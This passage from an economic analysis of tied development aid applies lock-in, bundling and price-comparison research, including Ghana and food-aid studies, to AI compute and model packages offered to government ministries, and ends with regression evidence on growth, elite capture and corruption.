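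A donor's incentive to tie aid also depends on its share of the recipient's aid. A donor that provides most of a country's aid has a strong interest in whether the aid works, while a small donor can win contracts for its firms and leave development to others. Knack and Smets (2013), in *Aid Tying and Donor Fragmentation*, found that donors with a larger share of a country's aid tie less of it. But a country that depends on one donor has few other funds it can shift to offset the tying, so whatever that donor does tie will constrain the country more.

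### Tying to prevent theft

A second argument for tying is that officials find it harder to steal goods than cash. *Moral Hazard and the Composition of Transfers* (Amegashie, Ouattara and Strobl, 2007) models this argument. Moral hazard here means a leader's temptation to misuse money when the donor can't see how the leader spends it. In the model, an altruistic donor gives aid in two periods for a public good, such as schools. The donor sees only how many schools are built, and doesn't know whether the leader is honest or whether building costs are high or low. The leader knows the costs and can steal untied aid but not tied aid. However, a school built with tied aid costs more.

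In an invented example of the model, an untied school costs $100,000 or $125,000, with equal chances, and a tied school costs $150,000. The donor gives $10 million untied. An honest leader builds 100 schools if costs are low and 80 if they are high. A dishonest leader with low costs builds 80 and keeps $2 million, and the donor cannot tell him from an honest leader facing high costs. If costs are high, he would have to spend all the money to build 80, so he steals it all instead. The donor sees no schools and ties all its aid in the second period.

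The dishonest leader refrains from stealing only to protect future aid. In the example he spends $8 million on schools that he could have stolen, so the untied aid he expects next time must be worth at least $8 million to him today. In the second period he has no future aid to protect, so he steals whatever he can.

Each $1 million of tied aid builds about 6.7 schools, while the same amount of untied aid builds nine on average if the leader is honest and none if he isn't. So the donor should tie if it thinks the chance that the leader is honest is below about 74%. A higher tying cost lowers that threshold, and a better record of building schools raises the donor's estimate of the leader's honesty. More generally, the theory predicts that donors who tie to prevent theft will tie less as a country's governance improves.

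Amegashie and colleagues tested this on aid to more than 100 countries between 1993 and 2003, measuring governance by Freedom House ratings of political rights and civil liberties. International agencies such as development banks did tie a smaller share of their aid where governance was better. Individual donor governments showed no such pattern, which suggests they tied aid mainly for other reasons.

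The model also treats aid in kind and aid restricted to the donor's suppliers as the same thing, but restricting suppliers by nationality isn't what stops the theft. A donor could protect the money without excluding the cheapest firm by holding an open international tender, paying the winning builder directly and auditing the work.

Free AI access offers some of this protection against theft, since an official can't put API credits in a bank account. But he can still direct them to a relative's startup. A company that gives away its own product also has commercial interests that the altruistic donor in the economic model lacks, so its decision to restrict the gift isn't evidence that it was worried about theft.

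### Bargains first, higher prices later

Lock-in can add a further cost when the contract comes up for renewal. The economist Paul Klemperer developed models of this in the 1980s, and *Coordination and Lock-In*, a survey by Farrell and Klemperer (2006), sets out the simplest version. Two identical firms compete for one customer over two periods. Serving the customer costs either firm c₁ in the first period and c₂ in the second, and changing supplier costs the customer s. In the first period, neither firm can commit to a price for the second.

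The reasoning starts from the second period. The rival firm will go as low as its cost, c₂, but the customer would also have to pay s to move. The current supplier can therefore charge just under c₂ + s and keep the business. Both firms see this coming in the first period. Winning the customer is worth an extra s later, so they compete until the first price falls to c₁ − s. Over the two periods the customer pays:

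(c₁ − s) + (c₂ + s) = c₁ + c₂

If serving a ministry costs $10 million per contract and switching vendors costs $3 million, the ministry pays $7 million for the first contract and $13 million for the renewal. The total of $20 million is what it would have paid with no switching cost. A cheap first contract followed by an expensive renewal is therefore not proof of a bad deal.

An initial discount can offset the higher prices a recipient pays at renewal, but only under conditions that an AI package can easily fail to meet. The most important is competition for the first contract, because firms lower their initial prices to win the customer from a rival. If a ministry accepts one company's package without seeking other offers, nothing forces the company to offset its later gains with an upfront discount, so tying and lock-in make each other worse.

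The ministry may also overpay in total even if the first contract is free. Suppose serving the ministry costs a provider $1 million per contract, and switching still costs $3 million. Full competition would push the first price to minus $2 million, meaning the provider would pay the ministry to sign. Firms are wary of such payments because they attract customers who take the money and never buy anything. If the price stops at zero, the ministry pays nothing at first and $4 million at renewal, for two contracts that cost the provider $2 million in total.

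Providers can also spend their expected profits on advertising and sales staff, which do nothing for the customer. They can exploit a locked-in customer by lowering quality instead of raising the price, for example by offering slower support or an older model. A ministry that negotiates a fixed renewal price still faces this risk, because quality is hard to specify in a contract.

Prices are harder to predict when a firm has to charge old and new customers the same, because a high price earns more from the old ones but a low price attracts new ones. A ministry that renews at a public list price is therefore partly protected by the provider's need to attract new customers. Farrell and Klemperer still think that switching costs are more likely to raise average prices than lower them. They favour public policies that make products compatible, but say governments should apply them thoughtfully.

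### Bundling

A full-stack package also raises the question of whether a company that dominates one layer can use it to take over another. American courts long assumed that it could. Economists associated with the University of Chicago argued that a monopolist can collect only one monopoly profit, however it splits the price among the products.

Whinston (1989), in *Tying, Foreclosure, and Exclusion*, quotes an example from the legal scholar Richard Posner. A customer will pay up to $1 for a computation that needs one second on a monopolist's computer and ten punch cards, which anyone can sell for a cent each. The monopolist can charge 90 cents for the machine and let the customer buy cards elsewhere for 10 cents, or it can require the customer to buy its own cards at 10 cents each. In the second case the cards cost the full dollar, so the machine has to be free. The monopolist gains nothing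 from the tie, so if it ties anyway, it probably has another reason, such as saving costs by selling the products together.

Whinston replied that the Chicago argument assumes the other companies making the second product can survive at any size. If they have large fixed costs, a tie can take away so many of their sales that they close. Suppose a cloud company with no serious rival builds its own security software into its service, and customers can't remove it. Independent security firms lose those customers, and some shut down. Prices may then rise, and buyers have less choice. Society as a whole could still gain or lose, because fewer firms means fewer sets of fixed costs to cover.

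Tying deters rivals most if the company commits itself to the tie, for example through the design of the product. It then earns its monopoly profit only on the bundles it sells, so it has to price them aggressively, which hurts its rivals. A marketing policy it could easily drop deters them less. Whinston also found that the Chicago argument holds when every use of the second product requires the first. The monopolist then gains from good, cheap competitors in the second market, because customers will pay more for the first product.

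Carlton and Waldman, in *The Strategic Use of Tying to Preserve and Create Market Power*, gave a different motive for tying, which is to protect the original monopoly. A firm that starts with a successful add-on may later build a rival to the main product, and tying keeps that firm from getting started. Carlton and Waldman think this explains why Microsoft built Internet Explorer into Windows, since a rival browser might have grown into a substitute for the operating system.

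*Tying, Upgrades, and Switching Costs in Durable-Goods Markets* (Carlton and Waldman, 2005) showed that tying can be profitable even in the case where Whinston had found that it isn't. This happens when the second product needs upgrades. A rival that sells the customer a better version of that product will also sell the later upgrades, so the monopolist ties from the beginning in order to sell them itself. A monopolist that rents out its products can raise the rent later, so it has no such motive unless customers face switching costs. Governments mostly rent AI models and cloud services, so this kind of tying would be worthwhile for a vendor only if switching costs are present.

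None of these arguments applies to every bundle. *How Economics Can Improve Antitrust Doctrine towards Tie-In Sales*, by the same two economists, advises ruling out antitrust cases against tying when the main product faces competition. A model developer with several close rivals can't force much on a ministry, but a company that controls access to scarce chips might be able to. The upgrade argument also fails if the customer can add a rival's product to the bundle, because the tie then has the same effect as giving the add-on away. So a government should ask which layer of a package only one supplier can provide, and whether it can replace the other layers after signing.

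### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a provider offers a ministry an AI package with a face value of $100 million. The tying cost is 25%, within the 15–30% range that Clay and colleagues report for ordinary aid. Switching suppliers when the package ends would cost the ministry $30 million.

Morrissey and White, in *Evaluating the Concessionality of Tied Aid*, deduct excess prices when they value the gift in a tied loan. The same approach, with a second deduction for lock-in, gives:

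value to the ministry = face value ÷ (1 + tying cost) − overcharge at renewal

The package contains goods that the ministry could have bought for $80 million at competitive prices (100 ÷ 1.25). At renewal, the provider can charge up to $30 million more than a rival before the ministry would leave. If it charges the full amount, the package is worth $50 million, so the ministry would do better with an untied offer of $60 million but not with one of $40 million.

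This calculation ignores interest and assumes that the ministry needs everything in the package and could spend untied money without getting locked in. The last assumption is reasonable if several firms bid for the work, because in the two-period model they would give back the renewal profit in advance. If the ministry would spend the $60 million with the same provider, it should deduct the overcharge from the untied offer too.

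Changing one fact at a time can reverse the ranking:

| Change to the example | Goods at competitive prices | Largest overcharge at renewal | Value to the ministry |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $80m | $30m | $50m |
| Rival bids at the start cut the tying cost to 5% | $95m | $30m | $65m |
| At renewal, a rival offers $20m towards the cost of moving | $80m | $10m | $70m |
| Moving costs only $5m | $80m | $5m | $75m |
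| Half the package arrives after market prices have halved | $60m | $30m | $30m |

If providers bid against each other or switching later is cheap, the ministry does better with the tied package than with $60 million in untied aid. If delivery is late, the tied package is worse for it than even $40 million in untied aid. The provider fixed the package's contents in advance, so half of it, worth $40 million at signing, would cost only $20 million to buy when it arrives. A ministry with cash could have waited and paid the lower price. Credits that the ministry can spend at the provider's current prices avoid most of this loss, as long as the provider cuts its prices along with everyone else.

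Falling prices have less effect on the overcharge. Suppose rivals would charge $50 million for the renewal period, so the provider can charge nearly $80 million. If rivals' prices then halve to $25 million, the provider has to lower its price to about $55 million. The ministry's bill is much smaller, but the ministry still pays $30 million more than a customer who is free to move. A renewal price fixed at $50 million in the original contract would limit the overcharge to $25 million.

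Fungibility could make all of these deductions irrelevant. If the ministry had already planned to buy the same package from the same provider at the same prices, the gift saves it the full $100 million, because it would have been locked in anyway.

### What a government would have to measure

The example needs numbers that no contract or press release contains. To compare a tied package with an alternative, a government would need estimates of:

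- what it would have bought from the provider anyway, which shows how much of the package really binds;
- the best available price for comparable goods and services on the dates when the package delivers them;
- the full cost of moving to another supplier at renewal, including staff time and the risk of failure;
- the price and quality of the provider's renewal offer next to what rivals would then charge a new customer;
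- the number of sellers that could supply each layer of the package separately;
- how much money or credit would go astray under the tied and untied versions;
- the size of the untied offer that the ministry could actually get, which may be zero.

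## How much tied aid raises prices: price comparison studies

The 25% tying cost in the worked example comes from the middle of the 15–30% range that aid officials and campaigners have quoted for more than twenty years. The range comes from a 1991 survey of older research. The few price studies since then broadly support it for ordinary aid goods and find a bigger price gap for food. None of them priced AI services, and AI packages differ from ordinary aid goods in ways that could make the range too high or too low.

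### Where the 15–30% figure comes from

The estimate that tied aid raises costs by 15–30% comes from *The tying of aid* (OECD, 1991), a book by the Dutch economist Catrinus Jepma. It is based on a range of other people's research and evaluations from 1960 to about 1990. Some studies from that period reported much higher costs, so Clay and colleagues treat 15–30% as a cautious lower estimate. Jepma considered such estimates rough approximations. Researchers could not see informal tying, and they rarely knew what a recipient would have bought without the aid.

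Much of the early work looked at one country's imports at a time. UNCTAD's *Proceedings of the United Nations Conference on Trade and Development* (1968), which contains Bhagwati's analysis, also includes studies of tied credits to Chile, tied aid to Iran in 1966–67 and tied aid to Tunisia in 1965. From the limited evidence of the time, Bhagwati concluded that the direct costs of tying almost certainly averaged a fifth of the value of tied aid. He added that in particular cases, tied prices at least double the alternative were not uncommon.

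Bhagwati's figure of one fifth is a share of the aid, while a tying cost is a percentage of the competitive price. If a fifth of the aid is lost to excess prices, the tying cost is 25%, as in the worked example. A tying cost of 15–30% means that the recipient loses 13–23% of the aid's value.

Sources differ on whether Jepma's range of 15–30% is an average, a minimum or a maximum. The OECD was using the range by July 2001, and its brief *Untying Aid to the Least Developed Countries* (2001) gives it as an estimate for "many goods and services". In 2008, the introduction to the study by Clay and colleagues described 15–30% as the clearly documented average, while the study's summary put the loss at "at least" 15–30%. The OECD's web page *Untied aid* gives the same numbers as an upper limit, with tying raising project costs by "as much as 15 to 30 percent".

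The web page also applies the range to a whole project, although price comparisons cover only what the recipient buys under the tie. Suppose a clinic program would cost $10 million without tying, including $6 million for imported equipment and the rest for local building work and wages. If tying raises the price of the equipment by 20%, the program costs $11.2 million, an increase of 12%.

### How researchers compare prices

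Researchers measure the cost of tying by comparing the price of a product bought with tied aid to the price of the same or a similar product bought without the restriction. The two purchases are hard to make comparable because the tied product may be better built, the seller may have to ship it farther, and the buyer may have more time to pay.

Including freight can raise or lower the estimated extra cost of tied aid. If the cheaper supplier is further away, a fair comparison adds the extra shipping to its price. But donors have sometimes tied the shipping too. According to UNCTAD, American law in the 1960s required American ships to carry at least half of all aid-financed goods. A study of factory prices alone would have missed what that rule cost the recipient.

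An invented example shows how much these choices matter. A country uses a tied loan to buy an electrical transformer for $1.3 million, delivered. A researcher could compare that price with any of the prices below.

| Comparison | Price | Tying cost |
|---|---|---|
| Cheapest factory price from any country | $900,000 | 44% |
| That price plus $100,000 for freight and insurance | $1,000,000 | 30% |
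| Also adding $60,000 because the tied machine has a longer warranty and wastes less power | $1,060,000 | 23% |
| Also adding $50,000 because the tied supplier waits a year for its money | $1,110,000 | 17% |
| Price the country itself paid for a similar transformer without aid | $1,150,000 | 13% |
| Price the tied supplier normally charges its export customers | $1,200,000 | 8% |

All six figures are correct, but they measure slightly different things. The 44% figure combines the effect of the tie with the effects of freight, quality and credit. The 17% figure is the closest to the usual definition because it compares the tied offer with the best alternative on equal terms. The 8% figure measures only how much the supplier raised its price for a captive buyer, and leaves out what the country lost by not being able to buy from a cheaper producer.

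Researchers must also decide how much of the price gap to attribute to the tie. Bhagwati separated the cost a recipient could not avoid from the cost of buying badly within the restriction. Many recipients did not invite bids even from eligible firms. Sometimes one foreign firm had worked on the project from the start and everyone assumed it would get the order, and in a few cases critics suspected corruption. If the transformer buyer could have bought the same machine from a second firm in the donor country for $1.2 million, then $100,000 of the extra cost came from skipping the tender.

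### Ghana's imports and its power project

Two of the later studies cover Ghana. *The cost of aid tying to Ghana* (Osei, 2004) compared the prices of the country's tied aid imports with those of bilateral imports that had no aid attached. The tied goods carried a significant mark-up, at substantial cost to Ghana. According to Clay and colleagues, the gap was especially large for more technologically advanced products.

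Osei's comparison has an advantage over one with world prices, because distance from Ghana, port charges and the general risk of trading there affected aid and non-aid imports roughly alike. But the comparison can understate the cost of tying. Ghana's ordinary importers may not have found the cheapest supplier either, so a tied price 10% above theirs could be 20% above the best one.

Osei thought the price gap arose partly because export lenders saw Ghana as risky. He argued that a better investment climate would give them more confidence and reduce the incentive to mark up tied goods. If he is right, some of the measured gap is not a cost of tying. For example, if tied goods cost 20% more than the alternative and half of that covers the risk of late payment or nonpayment, untying would save Ghana only the other half, because a supplier from any country would want the same protection on the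 same credit terms.

The risk argument applies less well where the donor pays the supplier directly, since the supplier has little reason to worry about Ghana's finances. Osei didn't attribute the whole gap to risk. He also wanted donor countries to open up the market for aid-financed exports, and he argued that the extra cost gave Ghana a case for having its bilateral aid debt cancelled, even if it could only have got the aid by accepting high prices.

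The other study, Osei's *How tied aid affects the cost of aid-funded projects in Ghana* (2003), compared the prices of the inputs that aid paid for in a single investment, the Sixth Power Project, with prices from other suppliers. It also found a significant mark-up, which Clay and colleagues report was highest for products that the donor supplied only once. That is plausible, because a one-time buyer has no earlier invoice to check the price against and no future orders to bargain with.

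Osei also calculated how the mark-up affected the generosity of the loan, using the shadow grant element, which is the ordinary grant element recalculated to reflect what the goods were really worth. The $100 million loan described earlier had a grant element of about 35% for a lower-middle-income borrower, whose repayments were worth about $65 million. If the loan is tied and the goods cost 25% too much, the borrower receives only $80 million worth of goods, and the gift shrinks to about $15 million, or 15% of the loan. A tying cost of about 54% would eliminate the gift. The DAC's formula leaves out the price of the goods, so it would still give 35% in every case.

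Studies that used this measure found large reductions. In Ghana's power project, the mark-up significantly reduced the concession in the aid. Morrissey and White valued British packages of aid mixed with commercial loans from 1988 to 1992. They found that some of the benefit of soft terms remained after excess prices, although these mixed credits lost more of it than other tied loans did.

In 2003, Aryeetey and colleagues asked project managers how much more their tied purchases cost than they would have under open competitive bidding. The answers ranged from 5% to 25%. Managers' guesses are weaker evidence than invoices, but managers may know about a delay or a poor fit that the price doesn't reflect. Clay and colleagues reviewed this work with the other studies after 1991 and concluded that mark-ups were often above 20% and that the newer research broadly confirmed Jepma's findings.

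### What the evaluation of untied aid could price

The next large study, ODI's *Untying aid*, was the second phase of the evaluation led by Edward Clay. In 2008 and 2009 it examined 21 projects, mostly in water and sanitation, in South Africa, Zambia, Burkina Faso, Ghana, Vietnam and Laos. Thirteen DAC donors, the European Union and the World Bank had supported the projects, alone or together. The World Bank's fund for the poorest countries served as a benchmark because its money was fully untied.

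Donors had reported all of these projects as wholly or partly untied. The sample therefore suited questions about how untied money was spent, such as who won the contracts and how the bidding worked. It was a poor basis for a new estimate of the cost of tying because it included no fully tied projects for comparison. Water projects are also hard to compare on price. A researcher can look up what a pump sells for elsewhere, but the cost of a whole water system depends on groundwater depth, road conditions and the number of villages.

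The OECD's *Untying Aid*, which summarizes the evaluation's results, describes a positive overall picture with important qualifications. Welford (2010), writing for the campaign group Publish What You Fund after the British launch, reported that one of the evaluation's central recommendations was more transparent procurement. Researchers can't compare prices that neither the donor nor the recipient publishes.

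Clay and colleagues had already warned in the first phase against using the older price studies to predict savings from untying. Those studies estimate how much a restriction adds to the price in an ideal open market. Removing the restriction does not create that market, because the informal rules and habits of aid remain and a few large companies may dominate the supply. A tying cost of 20% is therefore the most that untying could normally be expected to save on price.

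### Food aid

Researchers have found the clearest price gap in food aid. The OECD's *The Development Effectiveness of Food Aid*, which Clay and Riley prepared in 2006 for a DAC working party, conservatively estimates that sending food from the donor country costs at least 30% more on average than the alternatives. It recommends cash in most circumstances.

Food bought in the recipient country typically cost 40% less than food delivered from donor markets, and food bought elsewhere in the region cost 30% less, according to Clay and colleagues. If a shipment from the donor costs $100, the same food costs $60 locally or $70 regionally, so tying raises the price by 67% over local food and 43% over regional food. The gap lasted through the rise in world food prices around 2008.

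Grain prices are easier to compare than transformer prices, because maize of a given grade is much the same whoever grew it. Grain is also heavy and cheap, so shipping is a large part of its delivered price. Cardwell and Ghazalian (2017), in conference slides titled *Untying Aid*, cite a 46% premium on shipping for American food aid. If a tonne of grain costs $200 and a competitive ship would carry it for $100, that premium raises the delivered price from $300 to $346, or about 15%. This excludes any difference in price between American and local grain.

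Tied food aid can also be slow to arrive, which price studies leave out. Even cheap food does little for a family in a famine if it comes after the harvest. According to figures used by Cardwell and Ghazalian, direct shipments of American food take four to six months to arrive, compared with one to two months for local and regional purchases.

The food results are strong evidence that tying can be very expensive, but most of the reasons don't apply to AI. Cloud services don't have the cost of shipping on American vessels. Buying food locally also worked because nearby farmers already grew the same crop, whereas few low-income countries have a domestic company that sells advanced models or large amounts of compute.

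### Totals that rest on the old percentages

Campaign groups often express the cost of tying as a yearly sum. Eurodad's *Development untied* (2018) estimated that being unable to shop around cost recipients between $1.95 billion and $5.43 billion in 2016. Donors reported about $25 billion of aid as formally tied that year.

Eurodad calculated these totals by applying the established percentages to current aid flows, not by pricing a new set of purchases. If tying raises prices by 15–30%, the loss on $25 billion of tied aid is about $3.3–5.8 billion. The upper end of Eurodad's estimate is close to what the old range would give, so the lower end must be based on a smaller sum or a smaller percentage. Donors reported $26.9 billion of tied aid for 2018, according to *Strings still attached*, the South African website Polity's notice of Eurodad's next report on the subject. The same calculation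 would give a loss of $3.5–6.2 billion.

Such totals show that the problem could cost billions. But they are not evidence that the percentage is still right, because the total rises whenever tied aid does, even if suppliers have started charging fair prices.

New price comparisons from the past decade are hard to find. The shipping figure in Cardwell and Ghazalian's 2017 slides comes from a 2010 study, and the delivery times come from a 2015 one. More recent research deals mostly with how much aid is still tied and how tied aid affects growth.

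### Does the old range still hold?

Jepma's evidence is at least 35 years old, and it is unclear whether the cost of tying has risen or fallen since then. Buyers in poor countries can now get quotes from Chinese, Indian and Turkish manufacturers that barely exported in the 1970s. That competition may have forced European and American suppliers to cut their prices, including on tied contracts. But it may have lowered the best price elsewhere by even more, in which case the cost of tying has risen.

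Most of the matched prices are for goods, but much of an AI package is services. The evidence on aid services is thinner, but Clay and colleagues cite research suggesting that the excess cost of tied technical cooperation, which is mainly advisers and training, is systematically above the 15–30% band. Prices for services are harder to match, because an adviser from the donor country may know more than a cheaper local one, or may know much less about the country.

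Donors don't choose which aid to tie at random. In 2006 they reported 78% of their aid to mining as tied, but only 3% of their aid to banking and finance. If donors tie the kinds of projects where suppliers are few and prices are high anyway, then comparing tied mining equipment with untied office supplies would overstate how much tying raises prices. Comparing tied and untied purchases of the same goods removes this problem for the goods a study covers, but the result may not apply to other goods. A mark-up on power equipment in Ghana can't be assumed for banking software in Vietnam.

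Price comparisons that ignore quality can overstate or understate the cost of tying. A tied machine that lasts 20 years instead of 12 may be worth a higher price, so ignoring its durability would exaggerate the cost. Eurodad argues that tied goods are often worse because they suit local conditions and preferences less well, which would make the true cost higher than a comparison of invoices would show. Price studies also tend to omit the running costs and delays that Bhagwati listed.

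These objections are good reasons to treat 15% and 30% as rough estimates, but researchers using invoices, project inputs and interviews all found that tied goods usually cost more. The tying cost of an AI package might still fall outside that range. American companies sell some of the best AI models and chips, so a ministry confined to American suppliers may lose little by missing foreign ones, but a ministry confined to one company has no second bidder to limit the price. Osei's work in Ghana also linked larger mark-ups to advanced technology and to first-time purchases, and an AI package may be both.

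### What a price study of AI would need

A researcher repeating Osei's comparison for AI would first need unit prices, because "$10 million of AI support" could mean any amount of computing. For compute, the natural unit is an hour's use of one chip of a named type. AI companies usually charge for models by the token, a short piece of text, with separate prices for what the user sends and what the model produces. Staff licences are priced per person per month.

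The contract would also have to show the date, the length of the commitment, the level of support and the location of the data centre. The date matters more here than for transformers, because AI prices can fall sharply within a year. A researcher who compared a price fixed in 2025 with a tender from late 2026 would find a large gap even if the supplier had charged the market rate when the ministry signed.

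Public list prices are the easiest benchmark to find, but large customers seldom pay them. Tender prices are better where they exist, such as the rates per chip-hour that India's government obtained from competing companies for its IndiaAI program. The choice of benchmark makes a big difference to the estimated value of cloud credits. Suppose a provider gives a ministry $1 million in credits at its list price of $4 per chip-hour, enough for 250,000 hours. If a rival lists the same chip at $3, the credits are worth $750,000 and the tying cost is 33%. If a tender would have produced a price of $2, the credits are worth $500,000 and the tying cost is 100%.

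A tied offer can also be compared with the discounts other customers get. If OpenAI gives a foreign ministry the same half-price terms it gives American public bodies, the ministry pays less than the list price but no less than the US government.

Price comparisons need to adjust for quality differently for AI models than for machines. A price per token can mislead because some models use many more tokens than others to do the same job. Suppose the tied model costs $10 per million tokens and uses 2,000 of them to process a benefit claim, while a rival costs $4 per million and uses 6,000. The tied model then costs 2 cents per claim and the rival 2.4 cents, so if both get the same share of claims right, the tied model is cheaper despite its higher token price. The researcher would therefore have to run both models on the ministry's own tasks and compare the cost per correct result.

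Payment risk is easier to account for than it was in Ghana. A ministry that pays in advance exposes the provider to almost no risk, so its price should be compared with what other prepaid customers pay. If the ministry pays in arrears, the study should use a rival's price on the same terms.

Finally, the comparison has to cover the whole contract and the first renewal. A provider might offer a free first year and then charge $1.5 million a year for two years, while a rival charges $900,000 a year from the start. The first provider is cheaper in year one, but over three years the ministry pays it $3 million instead of the $2.7 million the rival would have charged, so tying raises the price by 11%.

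Little of this information is public for the current partnerships, and companies would resist disclosing individual discounts. As a compromise, governments could publish unit prices a year or two after signing, or share them in confidence with an auditor who reports only the average mark-up. Prices published that late may be too out of date to help a ministry negotiate, but a researcher could still compare them with tenders from the year of the contract.

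## Development, elite capture and dependence: statistical studies of aid

Price comparisons can't show whether a country that bought an overpriced transformer grew more slowly, whether its officials took a cut, or whether it kept buying from the donor afterwards. Economists have looked for these effects with regression, which estimates how one measure, such as growth, varies with another, such as aid, while holding other measured differences constant. Hundreds of regression studies have examined aid, but very few separate tied from untied aid.

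### Growth under tied and untied aid

Miquel-Florensa (2007), in *Aid Effectiveness*, compared tied and untied aid directly, using datasets from earlier research. These included Burnside and Dollar's, which covered 56 developing countries from 1970 to 1993, and Easterly, Levine and Roodman's extension of it to later years. The difference between the effects of tied and untied aid on growth was not statistically significant. Untied aid did better once the comparison accounted for each country's economic policies, and this advantage was significant for low- and middle-income countries taken together. Untied aid also did better among low-income countries alone, but not significantly.

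The finding in favour of untied aid therefore depends on adjusting for policy, which has produced unreliable results before. Burnside and Dollar reported that aid raises growth where policies are good. *Aid, Policies, and Growth* repeated their analysis with newer data for the same countries and years and did not find this effect. A longer sample, from 1962 to 2013, gave weak evidence that aid helps under good policies, but the years after 1990 suggested that aid could reduce growth whatever the policies. The advantage of untied aid appears only after adjusting for policy, so it could also disappear with different data.

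Newer, larger studies also find worse results for tied aid. Ganga (2025), in *Ties That Bind*, studied 157 countries from 1990 to 2018 and found that tied aid was associated with less growth than untied aid, even after correcting for the possibility that growth influences aid. The Center for Global Development's *The EU's Ambition to Tie Its Development Aid Will Undermine Economic Development* cites research on 152 developing countries between 1973 and 2013 in which tied aid slowed development, but does not give the size of the effect. The two findings are not independent, because both samples cover most of the developing world and include the years 1990 to 2013.

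Any such effect would also be hard to detect. Suppose aid raises a country's growth by half a percentage point a year. That is a generous assumption, since *Aid effectiveness and donor motives* (Dreher, Lang and Reinsberg, 2024), a survey of the research, found small effects or none for Western donors. If tying wastes a fifth of the aid, in line with the price studies, untying it all would add a tenth of a point. Growth in poor countries often moves by several points from year to year because of harvests, wars and commodity prices. A researcher who found that tying lowered growth by a full point should suspect that other factors were responsible.

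### Donors choose whom to tie

Comparing countries that receive tied and untied aid can mislead because donors choose which aid to tie. Suppose a donor gives the same amount to two countries. One has a corrupt government and a stagnant economy, and the donor ties the aid to keep control of it. The other is well run, and the donor leaves its aid untied. Over the next ten years, the first country grows by 1% a year and the second by 3%. In a simple comparison, tying would appear to have caused the two-point gap, even if both countries would have grown at the same rates had the donor tied the second country's aid instead of the first's. Economists call this the selection problem.

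Selection can also hide harm caused by tying. A donor may tie its aid to a country because its exporters want to enter that country's fast-growing market, and the country's growth will then make tying look harmless.

Donors seem to consider both their own commercial interests and the quality of the recipient's government. Dreher and colleagues describe solid evidence that a broad range of donors allocate aid in line with their commercial interests, for example by giving more to countries that import the goods the donor is good at producing. When the quality of governance falls by one standard deviation, the probability that a donor bypasses the government and pays a non-governmental organisation rises by up to 20 percentage points. In badly governed countries, selective donors also prefer kinds of aid that give the donor more control, such as technical assistance. A badly governed country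 is therefore likely to get both slow growth and more restricted aid, whether or not one causes the other.

Researchers can add a measure of governance to the regression, but this controls only for the differences that the measure captures. A better method is to find something that changes aid for reasons unrelated to the recipient. Dreher and Langlotz, whose work the survey covers, used politics in donor countries. When a donor's government is split among more parties, its aid budget tends to change, and this most affects the countries that usually receive its aid. If those countries then grow faster or slower than the others, aid is the likely reason. In 97 recipient countries between 1974 and 2013, they found no significant effect of bilateral aid on growth.

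Donor politics also affects tying. *Political Power and Aid Tying Practices in the Development Assistance Committee Countries* found that tied aid rises, both in amount and as a share of all aid, as more decision makers join the governing coalition. It falls when the coalition has more seats than it needs for a majority. One likely reason is that a small party whose votes the government needs can demand contracts for its supporters. But the same method may not work for tying, because a fragmented coalition may change both the size of its aid budget and the tied share, and a researcher could not then tell which change had affected the recipient.

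The labels "tied" and "untied" also cause problems. Devex's *Donors claim they are untying more aid* reported that donors described 88.3% of their aid as untied, while about half of aid contracts in 2016 went to firms based in the donor country. Some of those firms will have won fairly. But if half of the aid labelled untied was in practice tied, a true growth gap of 0.1 points between tied and untied aid would be measured as 0.05. This error would make tying look better than it is, so it can't explain the disadvantage Ganga found.

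Chinese finance does not fit easily with the view that tying harms growth. The Center for Global Development describes finance under China's Belt and Road Initiative, its overseas infrastructure program, as going to Chinese suppliers, contractors and labourers. Dreher, Fuchs and other co-authors found in 2021 that one additional Chinese development project raised a country's growth by 1.0 to 1.5 percentage points in the short term. They studied 138 countries from 2000 to 2014, using a similar method to the one used for Western aid, based on outside changes in the supply of Chinese money. Estimates for Western donors as a group were similar in that study, but across the literature the Chinese effects are larger and more consistent.

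The result suggests that what a donor builds can matter more than whose firms build it. It does not show that tying is good for growth. China finances many roads and power plants, which may help an economy even at inflated prices, and the same road might have helped more if it had been built after an open tender.

### Money that leaves the country

Elite capture is easier to study than growth because researchers can look for the money. *Elite Capture of Foreign Aid*, by Andersen, Johannesen and Rijkers, covers 22 countries that depended heavily on World Bank aid between 1990 and 2010. It compares the Bank's quarterly payments to each country with the deposits its residents held in foreign banks. In a quarter when a country received aid worth 1% of its GDP, its residents' deposits in havens known for bank secrecy grew by about 3.4% relative to those of a country that received none. Deposits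 in other foreign financial centres did not rise.

The increase in haven deposits averaged about 7.5% of the aid, so a $10 million payment would coincide with about $750,000 in new haven deposits. The share tended to be higher where aid was larger relative to the economy. The result held when the authors accounted for wars, disasters and financial crises, and when they used only payments that followed from the Bank's earlier commitments.

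The study's main weakness is that the banking data show depositors' countries but not their names, so some of the money could be honest profits that local contractors keep abroad. Even so, poor households don't open Swiss bank accounts, and the timing of the deposits is hard to explain unless some of the aid reaches people who do.

This aid was mostly not tied. The World Bank usually lets firms from almost anywhere compete, so restricting suppliers can't have caused the leak. If anything, the finding supports the defenders of tying, who argue that a government can steal cash more easily than goods.

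### Projects near home

Leaders can also capture aid by deciding where it goes. Dreher, Fuchs and co-authors (2019) located the birthplaces of 117 African leaders and mapped 1,650 Chinese projects on the continent from 2000 to 2012. They estimated that a region received about twice as much Chinese aid while a leader born there was in power as it did at other times. The bias was stronger around elections. World Bank projects did not follow this pattern.

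Comparing a region with itself over time deals with much of the selection problem, since its distance from the capital or its mineral wealth doesn't change when a new president takes office. But China doesn't publish a full list of its projects, so the researchers relied on a database others had assembled partly from news reports. Reporters may pay more attention to a new stadium in the president's home town than to one elsewhere.

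Aid sent to leaders' home regions was not necessarily wasted. Another study by members of the same group used satellite images of lights at night to measure economic activity. It found that Chinese aid increased the growth of lights whether or not it went to a leader's birth region, and that 10% more aid was associated with an increase of about 1.3%.

Favouritism occurs in American and World Bank aid as well as Chinese aid. Bommer and co-authors found that after natural disasters, the birth region of the recipient country's leader got between 50% and 86% more American emergency aid than it otherwise would have, particularly in countries with weak bureaucracies. While a country held a temporary seat on the United Nations Security Council, which made it useful to powerful donors, regions of the leader's own ethnic group received 26% more World Bank projects.

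### Bribes around Chinese projects

Isaksson and Kotsadam (2018) matched Chinese projects from 2000 to 2012 with interviews in which some 98,000 people in 29 African countries answered questions about paying bribes to officials. They compared people living near a project already under way with people living near a site where work had not yet begun. Since China had picked both kinds of site, differences between the two groups should not reflect how it picks sites. Together with similar work by Brazys and co-authors, the study suggests that people near Chinese projects reported 17–32% more incidents of corruption. Researchers found no significant increase around World Bank projects.

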